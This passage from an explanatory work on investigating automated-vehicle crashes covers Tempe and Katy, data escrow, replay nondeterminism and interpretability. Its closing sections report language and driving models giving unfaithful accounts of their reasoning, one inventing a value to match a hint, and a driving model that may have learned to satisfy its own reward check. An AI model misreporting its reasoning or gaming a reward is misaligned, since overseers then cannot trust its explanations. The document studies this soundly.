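The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what went wrong and reduce future risk. They can enter premises, examine vehicles and take records, but they do not assign blame or legal liability. Air accident investigators work in a similar way, on the theory that people speak more freely when they are not giving evidence against themselves. In Florida the family had to sue to obtain the snapshot. If an authorised self-driving vehicle crashed in Britain, an inspector could seize its computers and demand the manufacturer's copy of the data within days. These powers would not cover a car on Autopilot, because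 it is not an authorised self-driving vehicle.

These powers remain largely untested. Much of the Act depends on detailed regulations, and the government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The details still to be set include how long companies must keep their data. In 2022 the Law Commissions, which drew up the proposals behind the Act, recommended 39 months, enough to cover the usual three-year limit for injury claims. The Benavides plaintiffs first asked for the crash data 49 months after the crash, although Tesla had a duty to preserve evidence from the time they sued.

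### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

Investigators usually want the record of one accident, but researchers and rival developers could learn more from records of thousands of crashes and near misses. Companies rarely release those records. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people in 2023 who worked on automated driving, each at a different organisation (*My Precious Crash Data*, 2025).

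All the participants saw benefits in sharing data. One complained that test cars from many companies drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting "the same data over and over". But they objected that crash data reveal how a company works. The choice of events shows what the company considers dangerous, and the labels and format hint at the design of its sensors and neural networks. The failures show competitors, and perhaps lawyers, where the system is weak.

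The data are also expensive to prepare, because people have to find and label moments in the recordings, such as when the car misjudged a cyclist. One participant described an annotation department of 600 to 700 people. After spending that much, companies regard the result as their property, and another participant called data "the new gold".

Privacy mattered less than earlier research had suggested. Most participants' companies already blurred faces, and Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that privacy is sometimes an excuse. This finding applies better to training data than to accident records, where blurring a face may hide whether a pedestrian was looking at the car.

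Twelve people cannot represent the industry. The researchers found them through personal contacts, which probably favoured those willing to talk, and the sample reflects a Western view. Still, their reasons are plausible, and several go against the interests of the people who gave them. Most are reasons for not helping competitors, so they are much weaker reasons for refusing to give a regulator the full record of a crash in confidence.

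### Independent custody

Placing the data with somebody who has no stake in them could satisfy both sides. Sandhaus and colleagues propose universities as intermediaries, which would receive limited data for particular safety projects and publish what they could. Several participants said they would be more willing to share with academics than with rivals. Companies could also share a description of a dangerous situation, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a van, so that others can simulate it without seeing how the first company's car responded.

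Neither would help much after a single disputed crash, because the maker would still choose what to share. Escrow would help, because the car would send an encrypted copy of its crash record to an independent custodian at the same time as it sent one to the maker. The custodian would release its copy only under agreed conditions. This is technically feasible, since McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within minutes in 2019 and would have needed only a second address to send it to.

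The design depends on who can decrypt the copy. If only the maker has the key, it can still refuse to decrypt the copy, and if only the custodian has it, one dishonest employee could sell footage of an accident. A method called secret sharing divides the key among several parties. Suppose the key is the number 42. The car picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 42 + 5x. It gives the maker the point (1, 47), the regulator (2, 52) and the custodian (3, 57). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 42, but a line through only one of the points could cross the axis at any number. The regulator and the custodian could therefore open the record together without the maker, but neither could open it alone. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides even the approximate size of the key.

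A custodian that holds crash footage from every fleet in escrow would be an attractive target for hackers and would need funding. The rules would also need to specify a common file format. The privacy risk is manageable if the custodian receives only footage from the seconds around a collision and deletes it after a fixed period. European law is stricter for EDRs, which must not store the full vehicle identification number or anything else that identifies the car or its owner.

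The hash alone may be enough for ordinary driving, with a full copy placed in escrow only after a collision or another triggering event. The company would then keep its commercially valuable recordings of everyday traffic, and security could improve without shutting investigators out. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Stronger protection against thieves is welcome, but outsiders were able to recover the file in Benavides because its protection was weak.

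## How investigators reconstruct an accident from records

Investigators with a complete and genuine record still have to work out what it means. After the hypothetical collision beside the parked van, an investigator might have the taxi's log, footage from a shop's security camera, marks on the road and two witnesses who disagree. She has to combine these into one account and then decide which of several possible causes fits it.

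### From evidence to recommendations

The investigator starts with the evidence that will disappear soonest. A shop camera may record over its footage within days, and rain can remove tyre marks overnight. She also asks the developer to preserve the exact software version that was driving, since the next update may replace it.

Each device keeps its own time, so she has to align the clocks before she can put events in order. She can convert the camera's time to the taxi's with

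t_taxi = a + b × t_camera

where a corrects for the clocks being set differently and b for one running faster than the other. Two events that both devices recorded are enough to find a and b. Suppose the taxi pulls away from a traffic light at 100.0 seconds on the camera's clock and 92.0 on its own, and hits the woman at 700.0 and 692.6. Then b is 600.6 / 600, or 1.001, and a is −8.1. The camera shows her stepping out at 698.8, which converts to 691.4, or 1.2 seconds before the impact. If the investigator had simply subtracted the eight-second difference at the traffic light, she would have got 1.8 seconds, and the taxi would have looked 0.6 seconds slower to react than it was.

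Once everything is on one timeline, the investigator compares the log with physical traces. Tyre marks, damage and resting positions follow from the laws of mechanics, so she can use them to detect a wrong speed in the log. Witnesses are poor judges of speed, but they may know things that no sensor measured, such as whether a driver looked ill.

The investigator then asks what evidence each possible cause would have left. After a Tesla crashed near Spring, Texas, in 2021, the NTSB (2021) took a matching car to the site to see which parts of Autopilot would switch on there. The cruise control did, but the automatic steering was not available on that stretch of road. Autopilot needs both, so the test was evidence against the theory that Autopilot had been driving.

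An investigation normally ends with recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident. The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow them.

### Why safety investigators do not assign blame

The model for this work comes from aviation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, contains the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. Under the Annex, the only aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". The Annex requires countries to keep investigations separate from court proceedings and limits the use of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings for other purposes.

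Safety investigations are kept separate from court cases partly to encourage candour, which Britain's rules for its vehicle inspectors are also meant to encourage. Another reason is that a court decides whether somebody broke a duty, while a safety investigator looks for anything that could have prevented the accident, including changes that nobody had a duty to make.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites the agency's rule that investigations have "no adverse parties", and a federal law that keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Plaintiffs can generally use the facts its staff collect, but not the board's conclusions. Victims may therefore have to pay experts to establish again what public investigators have already worked out.

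Police and prosecutors run their own inquiries into a crash, separate from the safety investigation, and can assign blame. A driver who talks freely to safety investigators may still face charges based on other evidence.

### Manufacturers as parties to the investigation

The NTSB has too few specialists to understand every product it investigates, so it invites organisations with relevant expertise, usually including the manufacturer, to join the investigation as parties. Their technical staff help collect and interpret the facts. The parties may propose findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party.

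Only one of the three members of the group that examined the driving software after the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, was independent of the companies involved. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists an NTSB investigator as chairman, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division, and a senior technical adviser from Volvo, which built the car. Uber supplied a summary of the relevant data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded.

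The investigators could not easily have read the files without Uber. They also depended on Uber to explain the entries and to include everything that mattered. They could verify the data on the car's motion, because Volvo's own modules had recorded the motion separately, and the NTSB found that the two sets of data agreed. But nobody outside Uber had a second record of how the software had classified the pedestrian. Those entries are probably reliable, because they embarrass the company that supplied them, but investigators cannot count on that in every case.

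A party may also want to publish its side first. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released information about the crash. Tesla said it had already withdrawn. Removing a party is the NTSB's main sanction, but it also means losing the help the NTSB wanted from the manufacturer.

### Tempe: what the driving system recorded

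On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the system's log. The main entries were:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Result |
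|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Not treated as being in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar, a laser scanner) | Stationary | No history, so no speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | The new label erased the history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Not in the car's way |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown | Stationary or along the next lane | Each switch erased the history again |
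| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | History erased |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Not in the car's way |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounded, gentle slowdown planned |

The system predicted an object's movement from its past positions and the typical goal of objects with its label. Vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane normally travel along it, so the software assigned them that goal. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. The woman was walking steadily across the lanes, and a few successive positions would have shown this. But the software discarded her past positions whenever it changed her label, and it changed the label too often to predict that she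 was crossing.

The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB attributes both the failure to recognise her as a pedestrian and the failure to predict her path to this omission. The omission explains the failed prediction better than the failed recognition, because the same report describes software that could identify a pedestrian anywhere but did not predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross. The log shows which labels the software assigned and when, but not why it assigned them.

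### The one-second delay

Uber had limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a crash required more than that, the software waited one second. This gave it time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, although the system did not alert her when the pause began. If a crash was still unavoidable after the pause, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

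The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared, which was more than the system's limit of 7 but less than the 9 or so that police measured for this car on this road. But braking force takes time to build up. If the software had started braking at once and kept to its own limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car would probably still have hit her, at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The 4.4 seconds between first detecting her and recognising the danger mattered much more.

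Investigators can check the log against where the car stopped. According to the log, the operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact, when the car was doing 37 mph. The car came to rest 189 feet beyond the point of impact. It would have covered about 40 feet before she braked. Stopping in the remaining 150 feet would take about a third of the hardest braking the road allowed, so the recorded speed is plausible.

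### The operator and the company

The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse, and that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which operators noted unusual events. Data from the tablet showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records that police obtained from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

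A camera inside the car had filmed the operator's face. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. According to the log, she steered 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

The forward-facing camera made the street look darker than it was. The pedestrian appears in its footage only about two seconds before the impact, which makes it seem that the driver could have done little. Four nights later, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer in similar clothes with a bicycle, and the driver in that test saw the officer from 637 feet away. The test shows that the pedestrian was visible, but because its driver knew what to look for, it doesn't show when a surprised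 driver would have noticed her.

The NTSB allowed for this by starting its calculation when the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before the impact. It found that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The 1.9-second figure seems cautious, since the driver would have had about 2.6 seconds based on the distance of 243 feet.

Most of the findings about people and the company could not have come from the driving log:

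| Finding | Evidence | In the driving log? |
|---|---|---|
| The software kept changing the woman's label | Log and sensor playback | Yes |
| It held back braking for one second | Log | Yes, but the reason came from Uber |
| The operator was looking down | Camera inside the car | No |
| Her account was streaming a programme | Streaming company's records | No |
| An attentive driver could have seen the woman | Night-time test at the site | No |
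| Paving on the central reservation looked like a footpath | Site inspection | No |
| Uber rarely checked its operators' videos | Interviews and company records | No |

Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras that could show whether operators were using their phones, but usually checked the footage only after someone reported a problem. Even so, in under a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use.

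The company had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking while its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on, and the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed that the car's sensors worked perfectly. The result has some independent support. When Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, recreated the situation on a track with a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

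Uber's own simulation is weaker evidence. It showed that a later version of the software would have braked more than four seconds before impact. But Uber had changed the software after studying this crash, so the result does not show how the new version would handle a different situation.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Its recommendations included that Arizona have experts review every company's safety plan before allowing tests, and that NHTSA require and evaluate such plans. In a covering letter in December, the NTSB (2019) could only ask NHTSA to respond within 90 days.

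In 2019, prosecutors decided that they had no basis for charging Uber. They later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Katy: a driver who overrode the software

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the front of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told investigators he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system he was required to monitor. He remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and then the crash.

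Tesla gave the first account of the crash, in a post on X by its head of AI three days later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He wrote that the driver had pressed the accelerator "all the way to 100%", reached 73 mph, and was still pressing it after the crash.

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), followed on 15 July. It states, based on electronic data recovered from the car, that the driver engaged the system and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at over 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

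Covering Katy News called this independent confirmation of Tesla's statement. That may be too strong, because the report does not identify who decoded the data, and Tesla is a party to the investigation. Local investigators had also downloaded data from the airbag module and footage from the car's cameras, with the driver's consent, according to KPRC (2026). Tools for reading crash recorders are commercially available, so the pedal and speed readings probably do not depend on Tesla alone. Without Tesla's help, investigators would find it harder to check whether the driving software was on and what it was commanding the car to do.

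The pedal data come close to settling why the car went so fast. The software did not choose that speed. They do not contradict the driver's statement that he had switched the system on, since he could engage it and then override it. Nor do they show why he pressed the pedal. The main explanations are:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| He lost consciousness | His own account; he neither braked nor tried to turn away | Tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack, though a simple faint may leave no trace |
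| He mistook the accelerator for the brake | He pressed the pedal to the floor and held it there | He has not described trying to brake |
| He chose to accelerate | He had overridden the system's speed moments earlier; he had searched online for complaints that it was too timid | The searches were weeks old, and impatience does not explain driving at a house |
| The car was faulty | None reported | Investigators found no stuck pedal, trapped floor mat or mechanical fault |

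Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, alleging that he acted recklessly. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports their evidence that he held the accelerator down for about six seconds. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* argues that he more likely panicked and pressed the wrong pedal. Six seconds is a long time for such a mistake, but a driver who believes he is braking may press harder when the car accelerates.

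The role of the software is also unresolved. Pressing the accelerator overrides the system's speed, but Electrek notes that the software can keep steering. Drivers who find the system too slow may get used to resting a foot on the accelerator, which would make a mistake more likely. Avila's family has sued both the driver and Tesla, claiming that the system was defective and failed to prevent the crash.

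The car's route is also unclear. According to the court documents, the car signalled for a left turn before it sped up, but the NTSB describes a junction where traffic on that street has to turn right. The two accounts may refer to different junctions, which investigators could check by plotting the logged positions on a map.

As of the July report, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause and was still investigating every aspect of the crash. The two parties to the investigation were Tesla, which the family is suing, and the Harris County Sheriff's Office, which had announced the charge against the driver. Both have useful evidence and have already taken public positions on what happened.

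### Staged accidents with robots

Investigators of robot accidents have few cases to learn from, so Winfield, Webb, Jirotka and other researchers have proposed practising on staged ones. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) sets out their draft framework, which would combine data from their ethical black box recorder with interviews of the people involved. *What could possibly go wrong?* (2020), a short conference paper, outlines experiments to find out what such a recorder would need to save, but contains no results.

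The researchers have also used role-play in online interviews. Volunteers imagined finding someone who had been hurt while a robot was nearby. They decided what to do, then gave their observations and guesses about what had happened, as a witness might. This let the researchers study an alarming situation without putting anyone in danger.

Testimony and logs can provide different evidence. Suppose a neighbour finds an elderly woman on the floor, and her care robot has not called for help. The log could show whether the robot bumped into something, which way its motors were turning and whether it had a network connection. The neighbour could describe a rumpled rug that the robot's cameras never faced, and the woman might remember feeling dizzy before she fell. If she says that the robot pushed her but the log records no contact, the investigator has to consider both that her memory may be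 mistaken and that the contact may have been too light for the sensor to detect.

The advantage of a staged accident over a real one is that the organisers know the true cause. They could give one team the log, another the witness statements and a third both, and see which team gets closest to that cause. They could also remove one kind of data at a time to find out which kinds the recorder does not need to store.

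Volunteers in a role-played accident are not frightened or injured, and have no reason to lie. No manufacturer is protecting its reputation, and investigators can get the data without a dispute. Organisers can also stage only the failures they have thought of, so a recorder that works well in their trials may still miss data needed to investigate an unexpected accident.

### Errors that a record invites

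A finished timeline makes an accident look easier to foresee than it was. Readers of the Tempe log know that the object detected 5.6 seconds before the impact was a pedestrian who would be killed, but at that moment it was one radar detection off to the side of the car's path. The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the accident. Uber had trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators reported encountering them. That is much better evidence that the company should have expected such a pedestrian than anything in the crash log.

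People also tend to treat the last human action as the whole cause. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* summarised the Katy report as finding that the driver, not the software, caused the crash, although the NTSB had not yet determined the cause. The Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) was more careful, but still inferred who was to blame from what the driver did.

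The Tempe report is open to a similar criticism. It names the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors, yet it concludes that humans are very poor at monitoring automation. Uber's design relied on one person to do this for hours. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, but so might Volvo's automatic braking, or software that kept a record of the woman's earlier positions. Investigators can test for this error by asking which other single changes would have prevented the accident.

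Investigators can easily mistake missing data for evidence that nothing happened. Volvo's safety module contained no warnings from the Tempe crash because Uber's system had switched those functions off, not because they had failed to detect the woman. Uber's log contained no sensor or system faults because the software was working as designed. Nobody had tested the operator for drugs or alcohol. The NTSB ruled out impairment based on a police specialist's examination of her at the scene, which is reasonable evidence but weaker than a blood test.

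Investigators can also fill a gap in the record with a likely guess and then forget that it was a guess. The camera in the Uber car could not see the operator's phone, so the 34% is the time she spent looking towards where it probably was. In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman described it as time spent "looking at her cell phone", which was probably true of most of those glances but was still a guess.

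## Finding out why a learned component made an error

The log of the Tempe crash recorded every label the software assigned to the pedestrian, but not the reason for any of them. If a neural network assigns the labels, investigators may find no written rule, only weights learned in training.

After the collision beside the parked van, an investigator could try to establish three things about the 0.8 seconds that the taxi took to list the woman as a pedestrian:

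- The error recurs when the same software gets the same inputs.
- A particular change, such as a brighter image, prevents the error.
- Something in the network's training produced the error, such as a shortage of images of people half hidden by vans.

Knowing how to correct an error and knowing why it occurred require separate evidence. A developer who can remove the delay by using brighter images may still not know why the network performs poorly on dark ones.

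### Modular and end-to-end systems

In a modular driving system, separate programs detect objects, predict their movement and plan the car's path. Engineers decide what information these programs pass to each other, so the log can contain an object's class and predicted path, as the Tempe log did.

In an end-to-end system, engineers don't assign meanings to the numbers that pass between the layers of the single learned model. If a taxi with such a system brakes late, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the network failed to detect the woman or predicted that she would wait. The question may have no clear answer, because the network doesn't have to perform detection and prediction as separate steps.

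The industry is increasingly adopting end-to-end designs, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on a driving model of the same name. Developers can train the whole system at once without designing the connections between its parts by hand. Japan's October 2026 paper to the UN working group on automated driving adds that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. But it also raises concerns about visibility, reproducibility and root-cause analysis.

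Japan proposes to start by identifying the main issues, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group would then discuss them, including whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and finally consider amending the rules. The proposal contains no technical requirements yet. Reproducibility is a sensible place to begin, since an investigator who cannot reproduce an error can hardly test explanations of it.

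### What a replay needs

In a replay, the investigator runs the recorded inputs through the same software again. She needs four things:

- **Inputs.** These include the camera images at full quality, the car's own motion and any map or route. The recording must start early enough to rebuild the software's memory of the scene, which for Alpamayo-R1 covers two seconds.
- **Model version.** She needs the exact weights and code that were driving.
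- **Settings.** These include thresholds, such as the score of 0.5 that the taxi required before it listed a pedestrian, and any random seed. Alpamayo-R1 generates each path from random noise, so the same images can lead to different paths.
- **Timing.** She needs to know which images the software processed, and when.

Investigators can easily neglect timing when they replay a recording. If the taxi's computer was busy and skipped the one image that showed the woman's face clearly, a replay on a faster machine might process that image and detect her sooner. The error would then disappear for a reason unrelated to the network.

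Inputs can also be hidden. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a language model whose standard instructions contained the day's date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different processors, which looked like a hardware effect. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the real differences between processors.

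### Why a rerun can differ

One cause is rounding, which makes a total depend slightly on the order of the additions. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications, the main operation in a neural network, on three types of NVIDIA processor. With NVIDIA's standard software at 32-bit precision, none of the seven gave identical results on all three. Where two processors disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all seven matched exactly.

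These tiny differences can grow in a language model, because each word depends on the words before it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The models always chose the most probable next word, so in theory each should have given the same answers in every set-up. In a common 16-bit format, the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was 9 percentage points for one model's accuracy on competition mathematics and about 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for the length of its answers. The answers diverged where two candidate words were almost tied. Calculating in 32 bits removed nearly all the variation.

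Much of this evidence comes from data centres and applies only partly to a car. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the variation to server load, which changes the batch size and therefore the order of the additions. It also reports that one multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one processor, gave identical results every time. A car's computer does not serve thousands of customers at once, so this cause should be mostly absent. *DiFR* (2025) explains that if the model, software and device are all fixed and the code is suitable, an examiner can rerun a calculation once and check for an exact match. It is therefore safest to run a replay on the same type of computer as the taxi's. On another type, rounding could not plausibly raise the woman's score from 0.3 to 0.5, but it might raise a score of 0.4999 to 0.5.

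Making a model repeatable can slow it down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for language models on a server. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds per decision, just under the usual limit of 100, and a 34% slowdown would raise that to about 133. A car may not need the method used on servers, since much of the slowdown comes from handling batches of varying size, which a car may not have.

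Timing probably causes more trouble in vehicles than rounding does. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that programs connected by ROS 2, a common framework for robot software, do not always run in the same order. It also cites research in which repeating one driving test changed the result from pass to fail. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that repeating an identical simulation 30 times gave varying results. Removing the artificial sensor noise cut the spread by a factor of 2.8 but did not eliminate it.

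Simulators add variation of their own. A study cited in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA, a widely used simulator, were potentially unstable because of bugs and the way it draws images. That figure does not apply to replays of recorded drives, which do not need a simulated world. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) had already reported that many failures of Baidu's Apollo driving software could not be fully reproduced. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) identified collisions as a major source of variation in CARLA, which is a problem for anyone using it to study accidents.

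An investigator can deal with variation by repeating the replay and reporting how often the error occurs. If the taxi lists the woman late in 46 of 50 replays, the investigator has a good basis for testing causes. If it never lists her late in 50 replays, the replay may lack something that was present on the road, or the error may be rare, since 50 replays without the error are still consistent with a failure rate of about 6%.

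### Changing one thing at a time

Once the error recurs reliably, the investigator can change one input, keep everything else the same and run the replay again. Suppose she suspects that the woman's face was too dark. She brightens it in the recorded images, and the delay falls from 0.8 seconds to 0.2. Any edit might disturb the network, however, so she also brightens a patch of wall of the same size. That reduces the delay to 0.7 seconds. The effect she can attribute to the brighter face is the difference between the two reductions:

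(0.8 − 0.2) − (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.5 seconds

The edit has to be realistic. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects from the camera images given to driving models. They had five people rate three erasing tools and chose one that also removes shadows and reflections. They then rejected scenes that still contained signs of the object, such as the red glare of an erased car's tail lights. An investigator who erased the van but left its shadow on the road would also be leaving a sign of the van in the scene.

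This method gives the best available evidence that a particular change prevents an error, but it does not identify a single true cause. Lowering the taxi's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would also have made it list the woman sooner, but it would also have caused more false alarms. The result applies to only one scene. A verification tool might extend it to very small variations of the same images, but the investigator would need recordings of other pedestrians to learn whether the component generally has trouble detecting people with dark faces.

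### Attribution maps

Trying every possible edit to an image takes a long time, so it would help to know which parts mattered. An attribution map colours each pixel by its estimated contribution to an output, such as the score for "pedestrian". The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter.

The gradient can be zero for an important input. One example is the function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At x = 2, y equals 1, and a small change in x has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Yet reducing x to 0 would reduce y to 0.

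Researchers later developed methods that draw cleaner maps, but a clean map can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys what a network has learned. A map that explained the network's decision should have changed completely. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed, while maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Some of the failing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects in any picture without any training.

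A saliency map that outlines a woman beside a van doesn't prove that the network detected her, because the same outline might appear if the network's weights were random. An investigator with a copy of the network can check this by randomizing the weights and computing the map again. If the outline disappears, that shows only that the map depends on what the network learned, so a bright area is best treated as a suggestion of what to edit in the next replay.

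### Evidence from inside the network

Newer methods examine the values that a network calculates on the way to its output, which the investigator has to recreate through replay.

One method is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a single fact from the network's internal values, such as whether a pedestrian is in view. If a probe detects the pedestrian in an early layer but not in a later one, the network probably lost that information in between. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted whether a language model would use a hint. The probes did as well before the model had written any reasoning as another AI that read all of it. But a probe only detects that information is present, and the network may not have used it.

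An attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to a particular output and how they interacted. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from work by Lindsey and colleagues. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school. In the second, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and wrote out a derivation ending in 4. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach that answer.

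Each graph explains a single decision, which is what an accident investigator needs, and researchers can check the explanation by altering the feature and running the model again. However, the graphs come from a simplified copy of the network that leaves out some of its computation. They also concern short text problems, while a driving network processes video from several cameras. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts a model's internal steps into words to find where its stated reasoning goes wrong, but this is also a method for language models. No published accident investigation seems to have relied on any of these techniques. For now, investigators could most realistically use them to propose a cause that a replay can test.

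### Reasoning traces from driving models

Some driving models produce a written reason before they act, which could give investigators the intermediate record that end-to-end systems otherwise lack. Alpamayo-R1 takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, and produces a short trace giving the reason for its next move, for example that the car will move right because a stopped truck is blocking the left of the lane. It then generates a path for about the next six seconds. The trace is about 40 tokens long, so it must omit most of what the cameras show.

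The model learned to write traces from 700,000 video segments of real driving with explanations attached. AI models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the explanations, and people were to provide or check about a tenth. The labellers could see what the driver did next and explained it using the two seconds of video before the decision. The model therefore learned to imitate an onlooker's account of why a human driver acted, and the examples could not teach it to report its own calculations.

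NVIDIA used further training to make the traces agree more closely with the paths. To measure agreement, a program converted each path into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and compared them with the behaviour described in the trace. A trace scored 1 if both steering and speed matched and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results for a small version of the model. Each row adds a reward to those in the row above.

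| Training | Quality of the trace, out of 5 | Trace matches path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the examples | 3.1 | 62% |
| Reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 53% |
| Reward for matching the path | 4.5 | 85% |
| Reward for safe paths | 4.4 | 83% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only good reasoning, the traces became more convincing but described the car's actions less accurately. An investigator who judged a trace by how sensible it sounded would have been misled more often after this training. The 85% figure needs some caution because the automatic check that produced it also supplied the reward, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the check.

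A trace can match the path without influencing it. Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing the traces of four driving models and letting each model generate a new path. As a control, they reworded each trace without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the rewording. They compared the remaining shift in the path with the shift caused by blanking out the cameras. The table covers the three models they tested on the same set of real drives.

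| Model | Path ends on the stated side | Shift after rewriting the decision | Shift after deleting the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 19% | Under 1% |

AutoVLA's path usually matched the direction in its written trace, but deleting the trace affected the path more than changing the decision in it. The trace and path may agree because both follow the driving instruction the model receives. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more than AutoVLA did to the content of an edited trace, but the direction in its unedited traces predicted where its path ended no better than chance.

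That last result may exaggerate the problem. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, so they could have counted a car that moved left around a truck and then returned to its lane as contradicting its trace. But they also found clear mismatches when they inspected individual scenes. In one, erasing an object changed the trace from moving right to moving left, while the path stayed about the same. The new traces consistently stopped mentioning the erased objects, so the text reflects what the cameras show better than what the car will do.

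### Whether models disclose what influenced them

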